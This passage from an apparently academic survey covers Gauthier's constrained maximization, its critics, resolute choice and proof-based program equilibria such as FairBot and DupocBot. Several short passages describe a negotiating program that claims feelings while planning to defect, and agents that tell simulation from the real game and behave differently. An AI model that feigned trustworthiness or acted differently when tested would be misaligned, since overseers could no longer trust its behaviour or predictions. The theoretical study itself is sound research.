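The hitchhiker's problem suggests that an agent can benefit from being trustworthy. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, works out when this is so. He argues against the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who holds that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with agents it believes are also constrained maximizers, provided the result would be nearly fair and optimal, and acts like a straightforward maximizer towards everyone else.

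Let the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma be 1 for defecting against a cooperator, u'' for mutual cooperation, u' for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, with 1 > u'' > u' > 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the two simpler arguments that Gauthier considers first. The first favours straightforward maximization and assumes that constrained maximizers will cooperate with you whatever your disposition. You would then get r + (1 − r)u' by being straightforward and only ru'' + (1 − r)u' by being constrained. Gauthier rejects this argument because a constrained maximizer would not cooperate with someone it recognised as straightforward. The second argument assumes that everyone is transparent. No one then cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, who always gets u'.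 A constrained maximizer still gets ru'' + (1 − r)u', which is more whenever r is above zero.

Gauthier calls real people translucent, rather than transparent or opaque, meaning that others can tell their disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". He therefore adds p, the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and q, the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to detect a straightforward maximizer and is exploited by it.

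A constrained maximizer starts from u', the payoff when nobody cooperates. With probability rp it meets and recognises another of its kind, and gains u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q it falls victim to a straightforward maximizer, and loses u'. Its expected payoff is

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from u'. With probability rq it exploits a constrained one, and gains 1 − u'. Its expected payoff is

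u' + rq(1 − u').

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger, which means that

rp(u'' − u') > rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'.

Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the loss from meeting exploiters, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximizers get an average payoff of 0.433 and straightforward ones get 0.400. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, constrained maximizers average 0.383 and straightforward ones 0.433, even though constrained maximizers still recognise each other more often than not.

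The condition is easier to judge as a demand on each reader. Suppose that everyone classifies others correctly with the same probability a, and that the two players' readings are independent. Two constrained maximizers then recognise each other with probability a², and one of them misses an exploiter with probability 1 − a. With the same payoffs, constraint pays at these levels:

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Each reader's accuracy must exceed |
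|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 25% | 5 | 85% |
| 50% | 3 | 79% |
| 75% | 2.33 | 76% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 74% |

Gauthier's own definition of q is slightly narrower because it also requires the exploiter to recognise its victim, which lowers the 79% to 75%. But a straightforward maximizer defects against everybody, so it hardly needs to know whom it is facing. Both figures are far above the accuracy a Newcomb predictor needs with the standard prizes. They are also in the range that Wapner gives for lie detectors, so whether people benefit from constraint depends on how well they judge strangers, which psychologists have measured.

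The table also shows that constrained maximizers need to be very good at telling the two types apart when straightforward maximizers greatly outnumber them. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) expects both types to get better at detection, with p rising and q staying the same. Gauthier argues that when constraint looks irrational because people can't tell who is sincere, their real mistake is failing to develop that skill.

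Being easy to read can also hurt an agent. If others know that it will accept any deal that beats no deal, they will offer it very little. Gauthier therefore limits constraint to agents who cooperate only on nearly fair terms.

### Objections to the argument

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, attacks the argument where it looked easiest to make, for transparent agents. He describes a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is openly a straightforward maximizer. Row gets 3 if Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, but only 2 if all three defect. If Row defected as well, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating and would defect too. Row and Column therefore keep cooperating, and Level openly defects and gets more than Level would by cooperating.

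In groups of more than two, predicting that somebody will defect is useful only if the others can exclude that person. This problem doesn't arise with two players, because a defector has nobody else's cooperation to exploit. Uzan-Milofsky counts effective exclusion among the conditions Gauthier needs and finds that Gauthier hardly develops it.

Sobel also questions Gauthier's method of holding everyone else's disposition fixed while one agent chooses its own, because an agent may think that other people's dispositions depend on its own. Constraint would look better than the formula suggests if the agent's example would turn others into constrained maximizers and so raise r, but worse if its trustworthiness would tempt others to exploit it. The formula can account for either effect only if the agent can estimate how r would change.

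Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, raises another objection. Players must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and how well each of them does it must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that Ada and Ben are both constrained and read each other perfectly, but Ada doesn't know that Ben can read her. With the payoffs above, cooperating brings her 2/3 if Ben cooperates and nothing if he defects, while mutual defection brings her 1/3. She will cooperate only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to do the same. If she suspects that he can't tell what she is, she expects him to protect himself by defecting, so she defects too. Ben may then defect because he suspects that she has this doubt.

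Gauthier can answer that p is the chance of successful mutual recognition, so it already reflects doubts like Ada's. This answer is fair, but it makes his condition harder to meet, because p may be well below what we would expect from the players' skill alone.

Heath's alternative doesn't require dispositions to be readable. In repeated games, an ordinary maximizer will cooperate as long as defecting would make others less likely to cooperate later. Sobel, in *Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers*, likewise sets out conditions under which ordinary maximizers avoid trouble as easily as constrained ones. In such cases the predictor can rely on the agent's record and incentives, but it can't tell from the record which sort of agent it is dealing with. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that both sorts can be expected to play tit-for-tat, copying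 the other player's last move, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They differ in the last round of a game with a known end, where only the constrained maximizer still cooperates with its own kind. After 99 rounds of cooperation in a 100-round game, a predictor that goes by the record will expect both to cooperate, and will be wrong about the ordinary maximizer.

The most obvious objection is that the best disposition is to seem constrained and then defect. Gauthier's transparent agents can't do this, by definition. Among translucent agents, q already measures how often it works, so mimicry doesn't refute the condition, though it can easily stop agents from meeting it. Since mutual cooperation yields a utility of less than 1, the term (1 − u')/(u'' − u') is always greater than 1. If mimics pass as constrained as often as constrained agents do, p/q is at most 1, and constraint is never the better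 disposition, even when nearly everyone is constrained. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason why unconstrained agents find it harder to seem constrained.

### Dropping the disposition once it has worked

An agent that really is constrained, and that others read correctly, may still have the toxin drinker's problem. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which such an agent moves second. The agent became constrained in order to induce others to cooperate. Once the other player has cooperated, the agent no longer needs the disposition, and by the same reasoning that led it to become constrained, it should now get rid of the disposition.

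MacIntosh sees two ways for the disposition to survive. It could be a permanent mechanism, like a compulsion implanted by hypnosis, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it then prefers. Or the agent could have come to prefer cooperating with those who share the preference, strongly enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. Gauthier wants cooperation to be voluntary, rational and a real constraint on self-interest, but MacIntosh argues that he can't have all three. Under the mechanism, cooperating is neither voluntary nor rational. Under the changed preference it is both, but it doesn't constrain self-interest, because the agent is doing what it most wants. MacIntosh thinks the changed preference fits Gauthier's project better.

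Gauthier holds that if a disposition is rational to adopt, the choices it leads to are rational as well. Parfit argues against this with an example. An armed robber threatens to shoot Parfit's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Parfit drinks a drug that makes him crazy for a while and invites the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer work on him, the robber would do best to flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what Parfit does under its influence is not. This makes no difference to the robber, who needs to know only that Parfit will not give in. The drug guarantees that until it wears off. Likewise, whether a disposition is rational to act on matters less for prediction than whether it will last until the agent acts.

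Others may also detect a change of mind in time to react. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) assume that a player who intended to cooperate but decides to deviate believes that another player will detect the switch with probability α and defect in response. With the payoffs above, someone who expects the other to cooperate gets 2/3 by cooperating and (1 − α) + α/3 on average by deviating, so cooperation is better when α is above 1/2. But the risk of detection doesn't deter MacIntosh's second mover or Kavka's drinker, because the other side has already cooperated or paid by the time they act. It also doesn't deter a program whose switch leaves no observable trace.

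### Resolute choice

McClennen argues that an agent can keep to a plan without being compelled to. A resolute chooser adopts a plan because the plan as a whole serves it best, and later carries out its part because that is what it planned. An ordinary maximizer makes each later decision afresh, considering only which outcome is best from then on. A resolute chooser's preferences depend on the context, including the plan it has adopted. McClennen therefore finds it misleading to call such an agent constrained, since it does what it prefers at the time, even though it would have ranked the outcomes differently apart from the plan. He adds that the standard is still individual rationality, because those who know one another to be rational advance their own interests by cooperating.

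In the toxin puzzle, resolute choice lets an agent intend to drink the toxin and then drink it. Winning the million and being ill for a day is a better plan than any other the agent could expect to carry out, so the agent adopts it and sticks to it. The scanner's reading of the agent's intention then also predicts well whether the agent will drink. Resolute choice likewise lets the hitchhiker in the desert sincerely promise to pay and then do so.

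The obvious objection is that a resolute agent makes itself ill for nothing, since the money is already in the bank and the agent would keep it even if it poured the toxin away. A defender can answer that an agent who found this persuasive in the afternoon would have foreseen that at midnight, and so would never have won the money. Whether this justifies drinking the toxin depends on whether the agent should judge the plan as a whole or only what remains of it, and McClennen and his opponents disagree about that.

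A predictor can leave that dispute unsettled, but it has to know which kind of agent it is facing. A resolute agent and a naive one can have the same sincere intention at midnight, but only the resolute one drinks the next day. To tell them apart, the predictor needs evidence of whether the agent keeps to its plans once the original motive is gone.

Gauthier moved toward McClennen's view. According to Uzan-Milofsky, from 1993 onward he no longer defended the details of *Morals by Agreement* and rebuilt his theory around resoluteness. He also came to think that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong starting point and that the real problem was assurance, in which plans, intentions and trust matter more than a single calculation.

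### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt, anger and love make people keep such commitments even when doing so goes against their narrow self-interest. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating doesn't cheat, even when nobody would find out. This makes the person a valuable partner, but only if others can recognise the emotion. Frank thought that they often can, because feelings show in the face, voice and posture through muscles and reflexes that most people can't fully control.

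A reading of a person can fail because the person is pretending or later changes their mind, and guilt could help with both. Someone who doesn't feel guilt has trouble faking its signs, so pretence is difficult. Guilt also returns when the person is tempted to cheat, after the promise has already brought its benefit, so a change of mind is less likely. In MacIntosh's terms, guilt works like a changed preference. Gauthier also expected societies to raise people to feel guilty about defecting, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

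Mimics would benefit from copying these signs of trustworthiness, and if copying were easy, the signs would soon be useless. Frank gave two reasons why this need not happen. First, many of the signs are by-products of bodily reactions that had other uses, so honest people produce them without extra effort, while mimics have to imitate a largely involuntary reaction. Second, a mimic who acquired the emotion itself would produce the right signs but would no longer want to cheat.

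The other reason is that people inspect potential partners more closely when mimics are common. Suppose that, with the payoffs above, a cooperator can be sure of finding another cooperator by inspecting closely, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1/6. Inspecting then brings 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. Trusting whoever comes along brings 2/3 multiplied by the share of cooperators, so inspecting is better only when that share is below 75%. Below this level, cooperators inspect and pair up for 1/2 each, while defectors are left with one another and get 1/3, so cooperators become more common. Above it, cooperators stop inspecting and defectors get 1 by exploiting them, so defectors become more common. The population settles at about 75% cooperators, and mimics survive but don't take over.

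This result depends on inspection being able to detect mimics. If a mimic's signs were perfect, no amount of scrutiny would exclude it, and defectors would do better at every level. Frank's theory therefore assumes that most people can't fake these emotions perfectly, which experiments can test. It also applies only to agents that can't fully control their outward signs. Tolliver, the purchasing program, negotiates in text and can write "I would feel terrible about letting you down" just as easily when it plans to defect. Its closest equivalent to a blush is its source code, which determines its behaviour and also reveals that behaviour to anyone who can read the code.

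## Proofs about programs that read each other's code

Some agents defeat every predictor, however much it knows about them, so reading an agent's source code is not always enough to predict it. Knowing what these agents do makes the positive results about programs that read each other easier to understand.

### Agents that no predictor gets right

The simplest case is an agent that learns the forecast before it acts. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and an agent takes both boxes if it sees the million and only the empty box if it doesn't. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent takes both. If it predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes only that one. The predictor can't make a correct forecast, even if it knows exactly how the agent responds to each one.

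The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that hiding a forecast from an agent doesn't prevent the agent from defying it, because an agent with the same data and ability to calculate as the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the agent both have enough time to finish calculating. Either one can have enough time, but not both, because the longer one calculates, the longer the other needs.

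Suppose somebody claims to have a program, Forecaster, that reads the code of any program and correctly predicts whether it will take one box or two. A version of Scriven's agent can be written as a program, Contrary, that runs Forecaster on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Forecaster predicts. Forecaster either gives a wrong answer about Contrary or never gives one. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack, such as taking one box when given Newcomb's problem.

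These theorems rule out a predictor that is right about every program, but many particular programs are still easy to predict. One that ignores its input and prints "one box" needs no deep analysis. A predictor can also be right about every program in a restricted class. If every program in the class stops within a million steps, the predictor can run each one until it stops and see what it does. No program in the class can copy Contrary's trick, because it would have to run the predictor, which takes more than a million steps. This agrees with Lewis and Richardson's point that the side with more computing power wins.

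Agents can also make themselves predictable. If the boxes are transparent and an agent takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't, whichever prediction was made will be correct. Most of the programs below get their results by being easy to predict and by rewarding other programs that are.

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* adds a limit that applies to fallible predictors. Suppose a predictor is guaranteed to be right about 90% of one-boxing choices and 90% of two-boxing choices, each taken separately. The agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4, at random and independently of the forecast. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability s, it is right about a share s of the two-boxing choices and 1 − s of the one-boxing choices. These average 50% whatever s is, so the guarantee fails. Wolpert and Benford show that the same conflict arises for any guaranteed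 accuracy above one half, unless the agent always makes the same choice. Guaranteeing accuracy therefore also assumes that the agent can't make its choice independent of the forecast.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

A predictor with less computing power than the agent may still predict well if it can reason about the agent's code without running it. This can leave a clever agent worse off than a simple one, a problem known as "agent simulates predictor".

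Suppose the agent is powerful enough to run the whole predictor before choosing. It then works out what is in the opaque box and takes whichever option pays more, which is always both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can deduce from the code that the agent will take both boxes whatever the forecast is, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler program that always takes only the opaque box gets $1 million from the same predictor.

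The Alignment Forum's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several posts on the problem, including one on whether it is a fair test of an agent. One proposed solution is for the agent to choose a policy before it has calculated long enough to know the forecast, and then stick to it. This resembles McClennen's resolute choice. It works only if the predictor can verify from the code that the agent won't reconsider once it knows more, so the agent's extra computing power is harmless only if the agent reliably doesn't use it.

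### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Suppose that two players each write a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and that each program can read the other's source code before it acts. The payoffs are:

| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Your program cooperates | You 2; other 2 | You −1; other 3 |
| Your program defects | You 3; other −1 | You 0; other 0 |

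In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. Both players can also cooperate in equilibrium if each submits a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, while a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 0.

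CliqueBot can predict its opponent without modelling how it decides. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, and if the two match, the opponent is a copy of CliqueBot and will cooperate. This prediction is always correct, but it only covers exact copies. It is also accurate under deviation, because any change in the opponent's behaviour would require a change in its code, which the comparison would detect.

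However, a program's text can change without its behaviour changing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs is enough to make them defect. Two firms that had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would get 0 each. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

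### Cooperating on a proof

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. But two programs that try to do this by simulating each other will run forever. Barasz and colleagues instead study FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about both.

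FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can find a proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. The outcome is harder to work out when FairBot plays a second FairBot. Each program seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for about five minutes. About 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

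The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ in Peano Arithmetic". The theorem is that if Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. So it can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can also prove outright, and it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is surprising, because □φ → φ means only that φ is true if it has a proof, which seems harmless for any φ.

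To apply the theorem, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". □A → B follows from the code, because the second program cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does. Likewise, □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both cooperate. This statement has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "A and B". By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves that both cooperate, and each program finds the proof it searches for.

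The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs avoid the regress. Critch and colleagues outline the proof for this case as follows.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says, "If there is a proof of this sentence, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that there is a proof of Ψ. Combining what Ψ says with the fact that it has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
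3. If there is a proof that both cooperate, the programs find it and cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 1 to 3 prove Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate.

The whole argument is finite and can be written out in Peano Arithmetic. The self-reference in Ψ replaces the infinitely many steps that the regress seemed to need.

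FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which makes such a proof self-fulfilling when two FairBots meet. It has no rule for acting on a proof of defection. This difference favours mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which might otherwise look just as consistent, since two FairBots that found no proof would both defect.

### Why FairBot cannot be exploited

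If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. An opponent can't exploit FairBot by misrepresenting itself, because FairBot ignores such claims and reads the code that will produce the opponent's choice. That code already includes any later change the program could make, so a last-minute switch to defection wouldn't work either.

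But FairBot's forecasts are reliable only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds no proof, it defects as if the opponent were going to defect, but an opponent may cooperate even when FairBot can't prove that it will.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and some pairs cooperate even if they use different axioms. If someone rewrote one of them to defect, the other would no longer find a proof of cooperation and would defect too. A proof-based predictor therefore remains accurate under deviation, unlike a predictor relying on Tolliver's vendor. It also doesn't need a full model of how its opponent decides. In the argument above, each program uses only the fact that a proof of cooperation would make the other cooperate.

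Barasz and colleagues think FairBot shouldn't cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone. They compare such a program to a cold virus that could mutate to make its host sicker but doesn't, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators and scores 3.

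PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second proof. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates and finds none. Proving that this search fails requires ruling out inconsistent axioms, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. Gödel proved that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom. Confirming that a search succeeds is much easier, because the proof it found can be checked.

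FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. An algorithm can work out what any two modal agents will do against each other. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class is so restricted. But no program does best against every opponent, since for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Even among modal agents, any program that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with some sufficiently slow variants of FairBot.

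Barasz and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and unlimited time to search for proofs. They don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice.

### What a limit on proof length changes

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so Critch and colleagues study programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

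The limit can matter even when the other program is easy to predict. If k is 10, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. If k is a billion, which is about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

Two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The same argument with the two actions exchanged shows that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large enough, because for them a proof of defection is self-fulfilling. Most people expect the opposite. CupodBot looks kinder, since it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never defects against a cooperator. DupocBot looks distrustful, but it gets 2 against its copy, while CupodBot gets 0 against its own.

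Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions, which can also inspect each other's rules. Two institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to expect defection may stop cooperating when they become more transparent to each other. Before that, they should adopt policies more like DupocBot's, under which each cooperates once it knows that the other will. The analogy is loose, because nobody can write out an institution's culture as code, but it is a good reason to doubt that more transparency always helps.

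DupocBot also rewards opponents for being easy to analyse. It defects even against a program that is certain to cooperate if the program's code is so tangled that proving this takes more than k characters. If Tolliver often meets DupocBots, its vendor has a reason to keep the code simple.

How large k has to be is an open question. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists it among the problems that mathematicians could usefully work on, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate. Search time is a separate difficulty. Critch and colleagues' programs go through all strings in alphabetical order, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The order doesn't affect the result, so programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Programs likely to meet each other could carry the proof with them,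 because checking a proof is much quicker than finding one.

The result also holds without certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 0.9. If their random draws are independent, the probability is q², or 81%.

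### Simulation that comes to an end

Programs can also avoid the endless loop of mutual simulation by sometimes skipping the simulation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move.

When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, with probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything, which ends the chain. The chain continues past n levels with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs stop with probability 1. A choice takes 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on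 back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2 each.

To see whether a player could gain by submitting something else, suppose that the other program cooperates with probability c against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. With the payoffs above, a player gains 3 if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the deviating player gets on average

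3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with c and reaches its maximum of 2 when c = 1, so a player does best by cooperating every time, as Oesterheld's program does against its copy. A player who always defects gets only 3ε, or 0.15 when ε is 0.05. If ε is exactly 2/3, every value of c gives 2, and if ε is higher, defecting gives more. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3.

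The calculation assumes that the opponent can't tell the simulation from the real game. If it could, it would behave differently in the two, as an agent with that ability does in Newcomb's problem, and collect 3 each time. The formal model rules this out by giving a program the same input in both cases. A predictor that simulates a deployed AI system would have to ensure that the system's input is the same in both.

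Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. The outright cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's cooperative first move in a repeated game, and each level of simulation corresponds to a further round. Oesterheld uses the same idea to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for games played only once.

Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. Against an unconditional defector it cooperates with probability ε and loses ε on average. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains of simulation longer.

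The two approaches can work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that a proof-based FairBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates with certainty, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then copies this whenever it simulates FairBot, so it does cooperate with certainty. The existence of the proof would therefore make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem applies again.

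With three players, if each program has to simulate the other two, and each of those simulates two more, the simulations multiply faster than they end unless ε is at least 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers. A program can then work out which "round" it is in and make sure that every program it simulates is in an earlier one. This lets simulation sustain every outcome that the general theory of program equilibrium allows, which it can't do without shared random numbers, even with two players.

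Researchers disagree about whether simulation or proof search is more practical. Oesterheld argues that simulation needs less computation, while Critch and colleagues answer that a proof search can be fast if it tries the self-fulfilling proofs first. The type of opponent probably matters more than speed. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Anyone who has a copy of the network can still run it.

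### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit k, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are nearly mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because no opponent can exploit it. The symmetry is inexact because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other but doesn't leave their shared proof system unchanged, so a proof about one action might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

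In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

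DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the two programs and the two actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

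For every proof limit k, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Each program searches for a proof of what the other in fact does, but neither can find one within the limit they share. Full access to the other's source code is therefore not enough for either program to predict the other, though someone with a higher limit can predict both.

The result holds for Duclaux and colleagues' own proof system, and another system could in principle treat the two actions unequally. They also used their tools to correct a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone once the limit is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the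 program defects would also prove the quoted statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists when the limit is large enough.

### The cost of proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues worked through all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. They determined the outcome of 69. In each of the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its limit, something that is true only because a search fails.

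A program can confirm that there is no proof of up to k characters by checking every string, but a proof of this failure can't always fit within the same limit. A program called AntiBot, a version of Scriven's contrary agent that acts as its own predictor, shows this. AntiBot searches for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

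AntiBot can't find a proof that it defects, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So its search fails and it defects. Suppose that every failed search had a proof, at most k characters long, that it fails and of the choice that results. Then there would be a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot's search would have found it. Some failures must therefore take more than k characters to prove.

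This matters for DupocBot when its opponent cooperates by default. One of the twelve programs searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k characters, that the other program's search of up to k characters fails. If that proof is short enough, both programs get 2. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3, and the other program gets −1.

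Whether the proof fits depends on an unsolved problem in logic: how long a proof must be to show that a system contains no contradiction of up to n characters. Logicians know that it must be at least as long as some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n characters are enough. If any of the disputed proofs did fit, the system could prove in about k characters that it contains no contradiction of up to about k characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give both possible outcomes for each open pairing.

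PrudentBot also has a version with a limit on proof length. Unlike the original, this version can't switch to a stronger set of axioms and can only search for proofs within its limit. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same unsolved problem.

The results are reliable because a computer has checked them. The proofs by Duclaux and colleagues take up about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the lines over about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. A reader has to trust only ten definitions and the underlying library. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can confirm its own proofs without the confirmations becoming too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed this, and also that the length of a confirmation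 grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

They also tested which programs would survive in a population. They took eight of the twelve, matched them at random with the payoffs above, and let programs that earned more than average become more common. All 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, the survivors were unconditional cooperators, DupocBots and a third program called TitForTatBot. DupocBots were present every time, and they keep defectors out. A defector gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator but nothing from a DupocBot, so it can earn more than the cooperators' 2 only if unconditional cooperators make up more than two-thirds of the population.

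Two of the open pairings occur among these eight programs, and Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their simulations that the disputed proofs don't fit. On the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The outcome also depends on which programs are available. When they added two programs designed to defect specifically against DupocBot or CupodBot, the share that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. In all of these simulations each program reads its opponent's exact code, an assumption they relax in the other half of their work.

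## Formal models of partial knowledge about another program

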